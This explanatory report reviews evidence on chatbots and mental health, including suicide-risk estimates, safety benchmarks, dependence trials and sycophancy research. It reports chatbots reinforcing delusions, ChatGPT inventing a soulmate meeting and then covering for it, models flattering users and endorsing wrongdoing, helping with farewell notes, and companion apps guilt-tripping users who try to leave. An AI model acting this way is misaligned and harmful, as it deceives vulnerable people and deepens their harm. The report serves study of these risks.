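OpenAI produced the estimates by writing detailed guides to the signs of each problem, which outside clinicians reviewed, and then looking for those signs in real conversations. It warns that small changes in method can alter the results a great deal. Suppose that 1,500 of a million users express suicidal plans in a week. A detector that finds 90% of them will flag 1,350. If it also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users, that adds about 1,000 people. Unless the company corrected for these errors, it would count about 2,350 people instead of 1,500. More than 40% of the people flagged would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases, but it gives no error rates.

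The 0.15% figure covers only explicit signs, so it omits people who only hint. It is a weekly share, so it doesn't show whether the same people return every week. Some users show more than one kind of risk, so the shares can't be added together. The estimates count people in distress whatever the cause, so they don't show how many of them ChatGPT helped or harmed, or how many were in crisis before they opened it.

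OpenAI did publish separate figures on the quality of the replies. Clinicians compared answers to 630 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and found 52% fewer undesirable answers from a new version of GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. On OpenAI's automated test, the new version followed the company's guidelines 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were difficult, so the new version's 9% failure rate on the test is not its failure rate in everyday use.

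NPR was still using the 0.15% figure in August 2026. Since OpenAI calculated it, ChatGPT has grown to more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the shares have stayed the same, about 1.5 million people now express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT each week, and about 700,000 show signs of psychosis or mania. But the shares may well have changed, because the product and the people using it have changed.

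### How many deaths to expect anyway

The World Health Organization estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or about 9 in every 100,000 people. A billion people dying at that rate would mean

1,000,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 90,000 deaths a year

or about 1,700 a week. This is the base rate, the number of deaths to expect if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. It is only a rough guide. Young children rarely die by suicide and rarely use ChatGPT, which suggests a higher rate among users, but the mix of countries, ages and sexes could push the figure either way.

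If only one in 100 of those 90,000 people talked to the chatbot about how they felt, families would find 900 such conversations a year. Many would be painful to read because they would record the last weeks of someone's life. This would happen even if the chatbot had made no difference to any of them. A steady stream of tragic cases is therefore weak evidence that chatbots raise the suicide rate.

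The figure of 90,000 deaths is a prediction that assumes chatbots have no effect, so it is not evidence that they cause no deaths. Testing that assumption would require counting the actual deaths among users. If the count were 94,500, chatbots could have raised the rate by 5%, causing 4,500 deaths, or ChatGPT's users could have been slightly more at risk to begin with. Even the world total is uncertain by a few percent. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate estimate of 746,000 deaths for 2021, which is 2.6% higher than the WHO's. Among a billion users, a difference of 2.6% is more than 2,300 deaths a year.

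A total can also hide harm. If a chatbot talked 2,000 people out of suicide and contributed to the deaths of 2,000 others, the number of deaths would be the same as if nobody had used it.

The base rate is even less useful for judging a single case. Thousands of people die in car crashes every year, but that doesn't show whether the brakes failed in a particular car. If chatbots did raise the rate by 5%, then 4,500 of the 94,500 deaths, or about one in 21, would not otherwise have happened. The chance that a family is right to blame a chatbot would still vary from case to case, because one user may have asked only for recipes while another received help with a suicide note. An investigator has to look at the conversation, its timing and the rest of the person's life.

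The same arithmetic applies to the demand that companies alert families. Even if every user who died in a given week had told ChatGPT beforehand, they would be 1,700 of the 1.5 million who express suicidal plans or intent, or about one in 900. Almost all alerts would concern someone who was not going to die that week. Many of those people would still need help, so this isn't a reason to do nothing. But some would have spoken to a chatbot because they could not trust their family, and alerts might lead them to stop speaking to anyone.

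### Delusions

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite clear evidence against it. In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. Newspapers have since popularised the term "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis.

A plausible mechanism is that a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so once a conversation is full of talk about secret messages, replies that continue the theme become more likely. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, makes this worse, whereas a friend would eventually object or end the conversation.

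The clinical literature is mostly case reports. In 2025, psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged the belief and assured her she wasn't crazy. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication. The psychosis returned three months later, after she had stopped the medication.

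This is stronger evidence than a news story because doctors examined the patient and read the logs, but it doesn't isolate the chatbot's effect. The woman had slept very little and was taking prescribed stimulants, and either can contribute to psychosis. Before her relapse, she had resumed both the stimulants and long sessions with chatbots.

Heavy chatbot use may also be an early symptom of mania rather than a cause. Somebody who is becoming manic sleeps less, has more ideas and wants to talk, and a chatbot is available at four in the morning. The two explanations can both be true, since a person who is already falling ill may get worse faster with a chatbot that agrees with everything. In either case, the person's doctor should ask about chatbot use.

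To look beyond single cases, Østergaard and colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region. They found 38 whose notes suggested that chatbot use might have harmed them, with delusions among the most common problems. The true number could be higher, because few clinicians were asking about chatbots, or lower, because these notes don't establish that chatbots caused the harm. The study also can't show what share of chatbot users were harmed, since nobody knows how many of the patients used chatbots.

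A 2019 meta-analysis of international studies found about 27 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year. At that base rate, about 270,000 in a billion people would develop a psychotic disorder each year, and many of them would presumably mention their new beliefs to whatever they talk to most.

Some false beliefs that people form while using chatbots may not be delusions in the medical sense. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) reports that ChatGPT gave a Californian named Small a date, a time and a beach where she would meet her soulmate. When she visited the beach beforehand and couldn't find the bench it had described, ChatGPT changed the location. The transcripts show the chatbot inventing a meeting and then covering for the invention, which is a serious failure whether or not a psychiatrist would have diagnosed her with anything.

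### How safety benchmarks work

Researchers can't ethically test chatbots on suicidal people, so they use simulated ones. A safety benchmark is a standard set of test conversations for scoring how a model responds to people at risk. One of the best documented is VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health), whose current version covers suicide risk.

A VERA-MH test uses 100 invented people, or personas, who differ in age, gender, money worries, isolation, history of suicidal thoughts and willingness to talk about them. Clinicians set 30% of the personas at high risk, 30% at medium, 30% at low and 10% at none. A language model plays each persona in two conversations with the chatbot, of up to 30 turns each. Early simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely, so the developers instructed the model to match each persona's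 style and to leave if the conversation was making no progress.

A second language model acts as judge. It works through up to 35 questions about each conversation, most of them yes-or-no, covering five areas:

- whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk
- whether it asked about them directly
- whether it guided the user towards human help
- whether it was supportive without endorsing harmful thoughts
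- whether it was clear about the limits of AI

In each area, the judge rates the conversation as best practice, suboptimal, potentially very harmful or not relevant. The questions start with the most serious failures, and the first "yes" determines the rating. Developers can also use that answer to see what went wrong.

Some of the criteria closely match the complaints about Rottenberg's chatbot. The rubric penalises a chatbot that fails to ask about suicidal thoughts when there are signs of risk, and one that overwhelms the user with advice. But every VERA-MH conversation starts afresh, so the test can't reproduce a relationship that develops over months.

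Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked whether clinicians agree with the automated judge. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. Their agreement with one another was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The judge's agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81.

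These are good results, and better than they look beside the 71% to 77% agreement that OpenAI reports among its own experts. OpenAI's figure is the plain percentage of matching verdicts. If two experts each labelled half the replies undesirable at random, they would match 50% of the time, so 77% agreement would be only 0.54 on a scale that corrects for chance:

(0.77 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.54

Agreement shows that people can apply the rubric consistently, but nobody has tested whether a chatbot with a high score prevents suicides. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind the benchmark, and had trained on the rubric. They gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism. The study used an earlier version of the benchmark with only ten personas.

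VERA-MH is available only in English, and its developers say the personas mainly reflect people and values in the US. It is also too small to detect rare failures reliably. About 180 of its 200 conversations involve some risk, and a chatbot that failed dangerously in 1% of such conversations would have about a one-in-six chance of completing all 180 without a dangerous failure.

### Results, and who sells what

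Belli and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4. They report a grid of 20 numbers for each model and warn that a single score would encourage companies to optimise for it. Companies still use single scores. Mathew's *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI* reports that Spring Health gave its own AI 82 out of 100, up from 76 at the first attempt, and said it had outperformed general-purpose chatbots. AI Productivity's *New AI Therapy App Claims 95 on Mental Health Safety Benchmark* reports that The Path, an AI therapy company, claims 95 for its model, compared with 65 for the best consumer chatbots.

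Both scores come from companies with something to sell. Spring Health provides mental health care through employers and health plans that cover more than 50 million people. Its staff wrote most of the benchmark, and its *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* (2026) encourages employers and policymakers to require the benchmark. Hawrilenko wrote for the company in *We Need AI Chatbots to Identify Suicide Risk Every Single Time* that the goal "isn't to name winners or failures", which is hard to reconcile with the company's later claim to have beaten its competitors.

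Spring Health asked outsiders for comments and made the code public, so anyone can repeat the test for about $220 per company tested. But the personas are public too, and a developer could train a model to do well with them. Belli and colleagues concede that developers who report their own scores could do this, or could run the test several times and report only the best result.

Other benchmarks have similar conflicts of interest. The safety company mpathic works directly with AI developers, so the firms it grades are also potential customers. Its *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots––Including Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini* (2026) found that leading models generally avoided harmful replies about suicide but did worse on eating disorders, where the warning signs can look like ordinary dieting. The suicide test used 300 role plays designed by 50 clinicians, according to Axios' *AI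 chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

OpenAI's MentalHealthBench contains 1,215 invented conversations, more than half of them about everyday problems. Two specialists independently wrote scoring criteria for each conversation, and a third reviewed them. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* points out that OpenAI designed the test, used one of its own models as the grader and published the results. The models had improved but still had trouble asking for context and judging how urgent a situation was.

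The broadest independent test comes from Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. In August 2026 it published more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 157 invented users and 77 model versions from eight developers. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised information about real conversations to make the simulations more realistic. Both companies, along with Google DeepMind, also gave it special access to study their consumer apps. Transluce depended on that cooperation, but it published a template of the legal agreements along with its data.

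Newer models encouraged or assisted suicide in almost none of the simulated conversations. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. That is a large improvement, although 36% would be an alarming rate for a product that ill people use. Many of the simulated users were designed to be difficult, so these percentages don't describe ordinary conversations.

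Transluce also found that the consumer apps displayed banners with crisis resources but were otherwise not generally safer than the versions developers use. This matters for VERA-MH, which tests only the developer versions and ignores pop-ups and referrals to human staff. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated a user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still wrote fiction that appeared to be about the user's own suicide, and a few still helped with farewell notes, as ChatGPT had done for Rottenberg.

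## Dependence and other gradual harm

A chatbot can respond well in every conversation and still harm someone slowly, if the person comes to need it or stops talking to anyone else. A safety benchmark that starts each conversation afresh cannot detect this kind of harm. Researchers of gradual harm have studied emotional dependence the most, which means relying on a chatbot for comfort in a way that is hard to reduce or that displaces other support.

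Dependence is different from heavy use. A programmer who consults an assistant all day is not seeking comfort from it, but someone who writes to a companion app for ten minutes a night may be dependent if a night without it feels unbearable. Dependence is also different from liking a product. Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the urge to repeat it, and people sometimes keep wanting something they no longer much enjoy.

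Addiction is a stricter term. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) lists the signs that researchers have adapted from diagnoses of substance and behavioural disorders. They include preoccupation, distress when the activity is unavailable, needing more of it for the same satisfaction, losing control of the time spent, doing worse at work or with other people, and using it to escape a low mood. A clinician would look for several of these together, along with real damage to the person's life. The paper is about a less severe problem, "problematic AI use", which a person finds hard to regulate and which interferes with other parts of life.

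A widower with no close friends or family might talk to a companion app every evening and feel better for it. Since the app displaces nobody, the test of dependence is whether he could cut back. If he has tried and failed, he is dependent even though his mood has improved. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of companion app users, identified a group of such people, "Fulfilled Dependent Users", with some of the highest scores for problematic use. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes "satisfied dependents" who are less lonely but score higher on problematic use.

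The greatest risk to the widower may come from the company that runs the app. *Irresponsible Counselors* cites research on Replika, a companion app, in which users reported intense feelings of loss after the company abruptly changed or ended their chatbot relationships. Another risk is that if his evenings with the app are pleasant enough, he may never join the club where he would have met people. Such displacement is very hard to observe.

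A woman who talks to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day and could easily give it up may still have stopped calling the two friends she used to call when she was upset. She would meet the definition because the chatbot has displaced other support, even though her usage time would look harmless. But people also withdraw from friends when they are depressed, so a researcher would have to establish that the chatbot was the reason, for example by finding out whether she calls her friends again when she can't use it.

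People can also find their own dependence unpleasant. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of relationships with AI companions, one participant felt sad about venting to an AI because "it feels like I have no one else".

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

The best-known experiment on dependence is a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. The 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that the researchers recruited participants through an online research platform, paid them $100 each and registered the study's questions in advance.

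The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot: text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They also assigned each person to personal conversations, non-personal ones or a free choice of topic, which made nine conditions. At the start and end of the 28 days, participants completed questionnaires on loneliness (scored from 1 to 4), time spent with other people (0 to 5), emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) and problematic use (1 to 5).

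The conditions made no significant difference to any of the four outcomes. The paper's first version reported several differences, including less dependence with voice than with text, but the revised abstract reports none. Each version of the chatbot had about 327 users, so a comparison of two versions had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. The trial could have missed smaller effects, but it is fair evidence that using a chatbot with an engaging voice for a month does not make the average person much more dependent than using a text one.

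But people who chose to spend longer with the chatbot each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the month, showed more problematic use, and spent less time with other people. This was true in every condition, and Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's starting score.

The researchers did not randomise how much people used ChatGPT, so this result doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonely, though newspapers could easily report it that way. Adjusting for starting scores accounts for people who were already lonely on the first day, but not for someone whose relationship ended in the second week and who then felt lonelier and talked to the chatbot more. The average participant was slightly less lonely by the end, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT was responsible.

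Participants who trusted the chatbot more, or thought of it as a friend, were also more dependent. The researchers measured these attitudes only at the end, so trust may have led to dependence or resulted from it.

### What later studies add

In their month-long UK trial, Kirk and colleagues randomised how warm the chatbot was and found that how much people liked it diverged from how much they wanted it. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Yet people who had a warm version were sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and this sadness grew over the month even as they felt less understood.

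Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell, and 23% wanted the AI more while liking it less. If both trends were pure noise, about a quarter of people would show this pattern. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who had warm, emotional conversations instead of cold, political ones.

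These are early signs of attachment, which may or may not become dependence. "Wanting" here meant feeling sad when a conversation ended. Much of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Nobody tested whether participants found it hard to stop.

A smaller trial suggests that companion apps are not unusually habit-forming. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games every day for three weeks. The chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. This result doesn't rule out dependence in a minority of users.

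Longer studies have so far followed people without controlling their use. Suh and colleagues went back to 114 of the 149 people from a five-week experiment in 2024. Some had spent at least ten minutes a day discussing personal matters with a chatbot, and the others had used AI as they normally would. A year later, the two groups did not differ significantly in problematic use. The average score was low, at 1.62 out of 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint.

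People's motives for using AI in 2024 were a better guide to later problems. Those who wanted to use it at all for companionship or escape scored about half a point higher a year later than those who did not. Suh and colleagues calculate that using AI for emotional purposes accounted for 77% of the link between wanting companionship and later problems, while frequency of use accounted for 22%. If they are right, a company that looks only at hours of use will miss many of the people it should worry about.

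The survey measured emotional use and problematic use with overlapping questions, so some of the link between the two scores is built in. The original problematic use scale covers turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is very close to using AI "to manage my feelings", one of the survey's two questions about emotional use. The researchers also left out the scale's two questions closest to dependence, about irritability without access and failed attempts to cut down, because another questionnaire in the survey covered similar ground. People with mental health conditions were also less likely to return for the follow-up.

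*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start had no direct link with wellbeing at the follow-up. But people who were still heavily engaged by then spent less time with others in person, which was linked to lower wellbeing.

The effect along that path is small. An increase of one standard deviation in the intensity of chatbot use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people, and each standard deviation of that time went with about 0.14 of wellbeing:

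−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

A much heavier user's wellbeing would therefore be about a fiftieth of a standard deviation lower by this route, which no individual would notice. The researchers also measured all three things in the same survey, so unhappiness may have led people to stay at home and talk to a chatbot. But the heaviest users at the start were less likely to return for the second survey, and despite a statistical correction, the study may have lost the people it most needed to study.

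### Sycophancy and the training that produces it

A chatbot that always takes the user's side may be easier to return to than a friend who argues. Ordinary training can produce this sycophancy without anyone intending it.

When people judge which of two replies is better, a second program, called a reward model, learns from their choices to give every reply a score r. A standard formula relates the scores to people's choices:

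P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in a chatbot. Suppose that people choose an agreeable reply over a candid one 55% of the time, so that the agreeable reply scores 0.20 higher. The company then trains the chatbot to give high-scoring replies, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the standard version of this method, training carried to its optimum multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by exp(0.20 / β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the odds rise more than sevenfold, and a chatbot that used to agree half the time will agree about 88% of the time.

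Raters also judge a reply moments after reading it. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that these early judgements are misleading, since the warm versions lost most of their advantage within a month. Companies can counteract this by telling raters to mark down flattery or by collecting judgements weeks later, but the second option is slow and expensive.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Readers had judged each of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average.

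The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. The preprint by Cheng and colleagues describes two of them in detail. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which most readers had blamed them, then read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the readers. In the other, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

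| Difference with the sycophantic AI, on a 7-point scale | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Repair meant steps such as apologising or changing one's behaviour. A single conversation about a real conflict reduced willingness to make repairs by about 10%, a modest effect, but many people ask for such advice repeatedly. One likely reason is that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

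Participants also rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Because sycophancy misleads users but leaves them satisfied, companies have a commercial reason not to reduce it.

The experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised. Both comparisons were with another AI, so they don't show whether people would have been more forgiving after talking to nobody, or to a loyal friend, who may be just as biased. In the real conflicts, some participants may have been in the right. The paper's title mentions dependence, but willingness to return after one conversation is closer to liking the AI than to being unable to stop using it.

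Some companion apps make stopping harder more directly. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six of them, five of which used emotional manipulation when a user tried to say goodbye. The tactics, which included making the user feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something, kept people talking longer. They are better evidence that a product encourages dependence than a high rating is, because they work on people who have already decided to leave.

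### Does loneliness lead to chatbots, or chatbots to loneliness?

Surveys often find that people who use AI for company are lonelier than others, as Gallup did among young people in 16 countries. A large gap could arise just because lonely people are more interested in chatbots. For example, if 20 people in a group of 100 are lonely, and 30% of the lonely people and 10% of the others use a companion app, there will be 14 users, 6 of them lonely. So 43% of users would be lonely, compared with 16% of non-users, even if the app had no effect on anybody.

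Research on depression has the same difficulty. HealthDay's *Greater generative AI use tied to more depressive symptoms* (2026) describes a survey of 20,847 US adults in which those who used AI more had slightly more symptoms. Among people aged 45 to 64, daily users had 50% higher odds of at least moderate depression, according to HMP Global Learning Network. When the same research group later followed people over several surveys, it found no evidence that regular use causes depression.

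*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) is the most direct attempt to establish whether loneliness or turning to AI for companionship comes first. Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times over a year. According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), 2,149 people completed at least one survey, 979 completed all four, and between 26% and 30% said each time that they had recently used chatbots socially.

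Folk and Dunn found that people who felt emotionally isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months after that. They measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still turned to chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not lead to less connection. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier. They urge caution because their analysis was exploratory.

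Randomised trials have found little sign that chatbots deepen loneliness within a few weeks. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm and cold versions did not differ discernibly in their effect on a combined score for loneliness and social connection, and the Replika trial found no significant social harm compared with word games. Suh and colleagues cite experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness. These results don't rule out a slow effect over a year. Yutong Zhang, quoted by Stanford HAI in *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, calls AI companionship a "social snack", which suggests that it can relieve loneliness briefly without meeting much of a person's longer-term need for connection.

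Repeated surveys are better at separating cause from effect if researchers compare each person's loneliness with that person's usual level, which removes the influence of lasting differences such as shyness. A randomised trial would be more convincing. To find out whether chatbots deepen loneliness, researchers can ask randomly chosen users to cut down for several months. They cannot ethically make people lonely to test whether loneliness increases chatbot use, but they could offer randomly chosen lonely users a place in a befriending scheme and see whether their chatbot use falls.

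### Should dependence be an illness?

Some psychiatrists and researchers already study gaming, gambling and other online behaviour together as "problematic usage of the internet". *Problematic Generative AI Use* (2026), a short article in the December issue of The Lancet Psychiatry, presents generative AI as the "next frontier" of that problem. The article follows a report from the journal's commission on internet use. It describes an umbrella term as useful for coordinating research, but notes that the types of problematic use differ substantially in what makes them risky.

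The practical case for the proposal is strong. Researchers could adapt existing questionnaires instead of inventing dozens of incompatible ones, and clinicians could try treatments that help people with other compulsive online habits. A recognised name might also make it easier for someone to ask a doctor for help.

Critics reply that this risks treating ordinary reliance as an illness. Many people would be upset to lose their phone or car for a week, and we don't usually think they need treatment. Suh and colleagues summarise the critics' argument as saying that intensive use of ChatGPT should not count as a disorder without clear evidence of impaired control, distress, negative consequences and difficulty functioning. Researchers gave similar warnings about other technologies before ChatGPT existed.

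One of the borrowed criteria fits chatbots especially badly. Playing games to escape a low mood is a possible warning sign, but people who use a chatbot for support are by definition trying to relieve a low mood, as are people who see a therapist. A questionnaire that counts this as a symptom will give higher scores to everyone who uses a chatbot for support, including people the chatbot helps.

The World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder could answer much of the objection. It requires that a person lose control over gaming, put it ahead of other activities, continue despite harm, and be seriously impaired, normally for at least a year. Under a similar rule for chatbots, the widower whose evening conversations make him feel better would not have a disorder, even if he found it hard to cut back. The woman who stopped calling her friends probably wouldn't either, unless the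 loss began to damage the rest of her life.

But such a high threshold would leave out most of the gradual harm this research concerns, which is mild and may affect many more people. A diagnosis also directs attention to the user rather than the app. If an app makes people feel guilty for saying goodbye, changing the app is better than treating its users one at a time.

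## What evidence would close the gap

The case for closing the evidence gap that PATH describes has four premises:

1. Many people use AI for mental health support.
2. It may affect them a great deal, for better or worse.
3. Existing studies do not measure those effects.
4. Better studies are feasible.

If all of these are true, somebody should run the better studies.

The claim about use is the safest. Survey estimates of the share of people who seek support vary, but even the 2.7% that the Oxford researchers found among English pupils would be 27 million people if it applied to ChatGPT's billion weekly users.

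AI may affect people a great deal even though trials have mostly found small average effects, because small averages can matter in large populations. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who discussed their emotions ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse off than people who discussed politics. Suppose 10% of those 27 million people score above a questionnaire's threshold for depression. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would push about 300,000 more people over the threshold. The same average could also occur if 94 people in 100 were unaffected and six got worse by one standard deviation, which is between five and six points on the PHQ-9.

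The claim that existing studies do not measure the effects is too strong. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) noted that the studies showing benefits had tested purpose-built tools, and that research on general-purpose chatbots had used methods too weak for firm conclusions. Randomised trials of ordinary assistants have appeared since, but they lasted weeks and measured average effects. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, write that evaluations of mental health chatbots have rarely monitored for harm. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) points out that people use self-help tools much less in everyday life than in trials, so even a sound trial may overstate what a product achieves in ordinary use.

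Better studies are easier to run for some questions than for others. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomised trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app, with students at several institutions, so trials of purpose-built products are practical. A trial with deaths as the outcome would be far harder to run. The Flourish researchers found no significant differences between groups of users after correcting for the number of comparisons. This is only weak evidence that the app works equally well for everyone, because such comparisons need large samples.

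### Is enough known to act now?

Leibowicz and Saltz warn that arguments over evidence let social media companies delay accountability until the harm was egregious. They think AI companies will sometimes have to act before the evidence is conclusive. The American Psychological Association already wants laws to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals.

For some decisions this is right. Nobody needs a trial to conclude that a chatbot should not write a suicide note or claim a licence it doesn't have, and preventing either barely affects other users. Other decisions need better evidence because a mistake would do more harm. Making assistants refuse all talk of distress, for example, could cut people off from the only help they have, and a health ministry that pays for a chatbot has less to spend on counsellors.

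Companies should fix obvious faults without waiting for research, but the research is still needed. Acting can even produce evidence. If a government introduced a safety rule one region at a time, in random order, researchers could compare the regions that already had the rule with those still waiting.

### Why the studies are hard to do

Trials take longer to run and publish than AI models stay in use. PATH's Kenyan trial stopped enrolling patients in July 2025, and its results came out in June 2026. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT users to give up AI for two weeks, finished the study in July 2026 and published *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* in November. Even four months is long enough for a company to replace its model. Results stay useful for longer if they concern something that outlasts a single version, such as the effect of flattery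 or of having an assistant at all.

Companies also hold the records of what people type, and Mills Rodrigo blames much of the knowledge gap on the companies' "intentional opacity". Without those records, researchers have to ask people how much they use AI, and the answers can mislead. Two weeks after Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who had given up AI for a fortnight reported using it much less than the comparison group did. But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT usage records, recorded use did not differ significantly between the groups.

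Another problem is that people in a control group can open a chatbot whenever they like. Suppose 90% of the people assigned to use a chatbot do, but 40% of those assigned to go without use one too. The groups then differ in use by only 50 percentage points, and the trial will show about half the chatbot's true effect. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many participants.

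The last obstacle is that the worst harms are rare, so even a well-run trial may be far too small to detect them.

### The rule of three

Suppose that 300 people use a chatbot in a study and none of them comes to serious harm. If the true risk of harm is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

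(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a study of 300 participants finds no cases of serious harm, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of harm is about 3/300, or 1%, by a shortcut called the rule of three. A product that seriously harmed 1% of its users, or 10,000 in a million, would still have about a 5% chance of getting through the study without a single case.

In Slingshot's pilot of Ash, Hull and colleagues followed 299 adults. Even if no participant had been harmed, a study of that size could not rule out a 1% risk of harm. Ruling out a risk above one in 10,000 would take 30,000 participants with no cases of harm. These calculations also assume that the participants are like the product's ordinary users and that the researchers would notice any harm. Trials that exclude suicidal people do not meet the first assumption.

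Suicide is harder still, because researchers have to detect a change in a base rate of only about 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year. For rare events, a standard formula gives the number of people needed in each of two equal groups:

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups, and 7.85 is the value for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold for false alarms. These are the totals if everyone follows instructions and the study lasts a year.

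| Increase in the suicide rate | Participants needed in total |
|---|---|
| 100% | 520,000 |
| 50% | 1.7 million |
| 25% | 6.3 million |
| 10% | 37 million |
| 5% | 143 million |

No ordinary trial could be this large. Researchers would need fewer people if they studied an outcome more common than suicide. If hospital treatment for self-harm were 20 times as frequent, for example, about 310,000 people would be enough to detect a 25% increase in it. Researchers could also recruit people at higher risk, such as patients who have just left a psychiatric ward, but giving those patients an untested chatbot would be hard to justify. Otherwise, they need data on the scale of a national health system or a company like OpenAI.

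### Trials that change how much people use AI

Several study designs could avoid one or more of these obstacles. They need different things from companies and put different kinds of private information at risk.

| Design | What researchers need from the company | Main privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging or limiting use | Usually nothing | Researchers monitor participants' use |
| Staggered release of a feature | Control over who gets it first, and records of what follows | Users may not know they are in an experiment |
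| Donated chat logs | A way for users to export their conversations | Intimate conversations, including other people's secrets |
| Linkage to health records | Account data, unless users donate it | Highest, since it joins a person's chats to their medical history |
| Harm reports | Nothing from public reports, though companies could add their own | Details of a crisis, sometimes about a person who has died |
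| Repeated tests of new models | Access to each model, ideally through the consumer app | Little or none if the users are invented |

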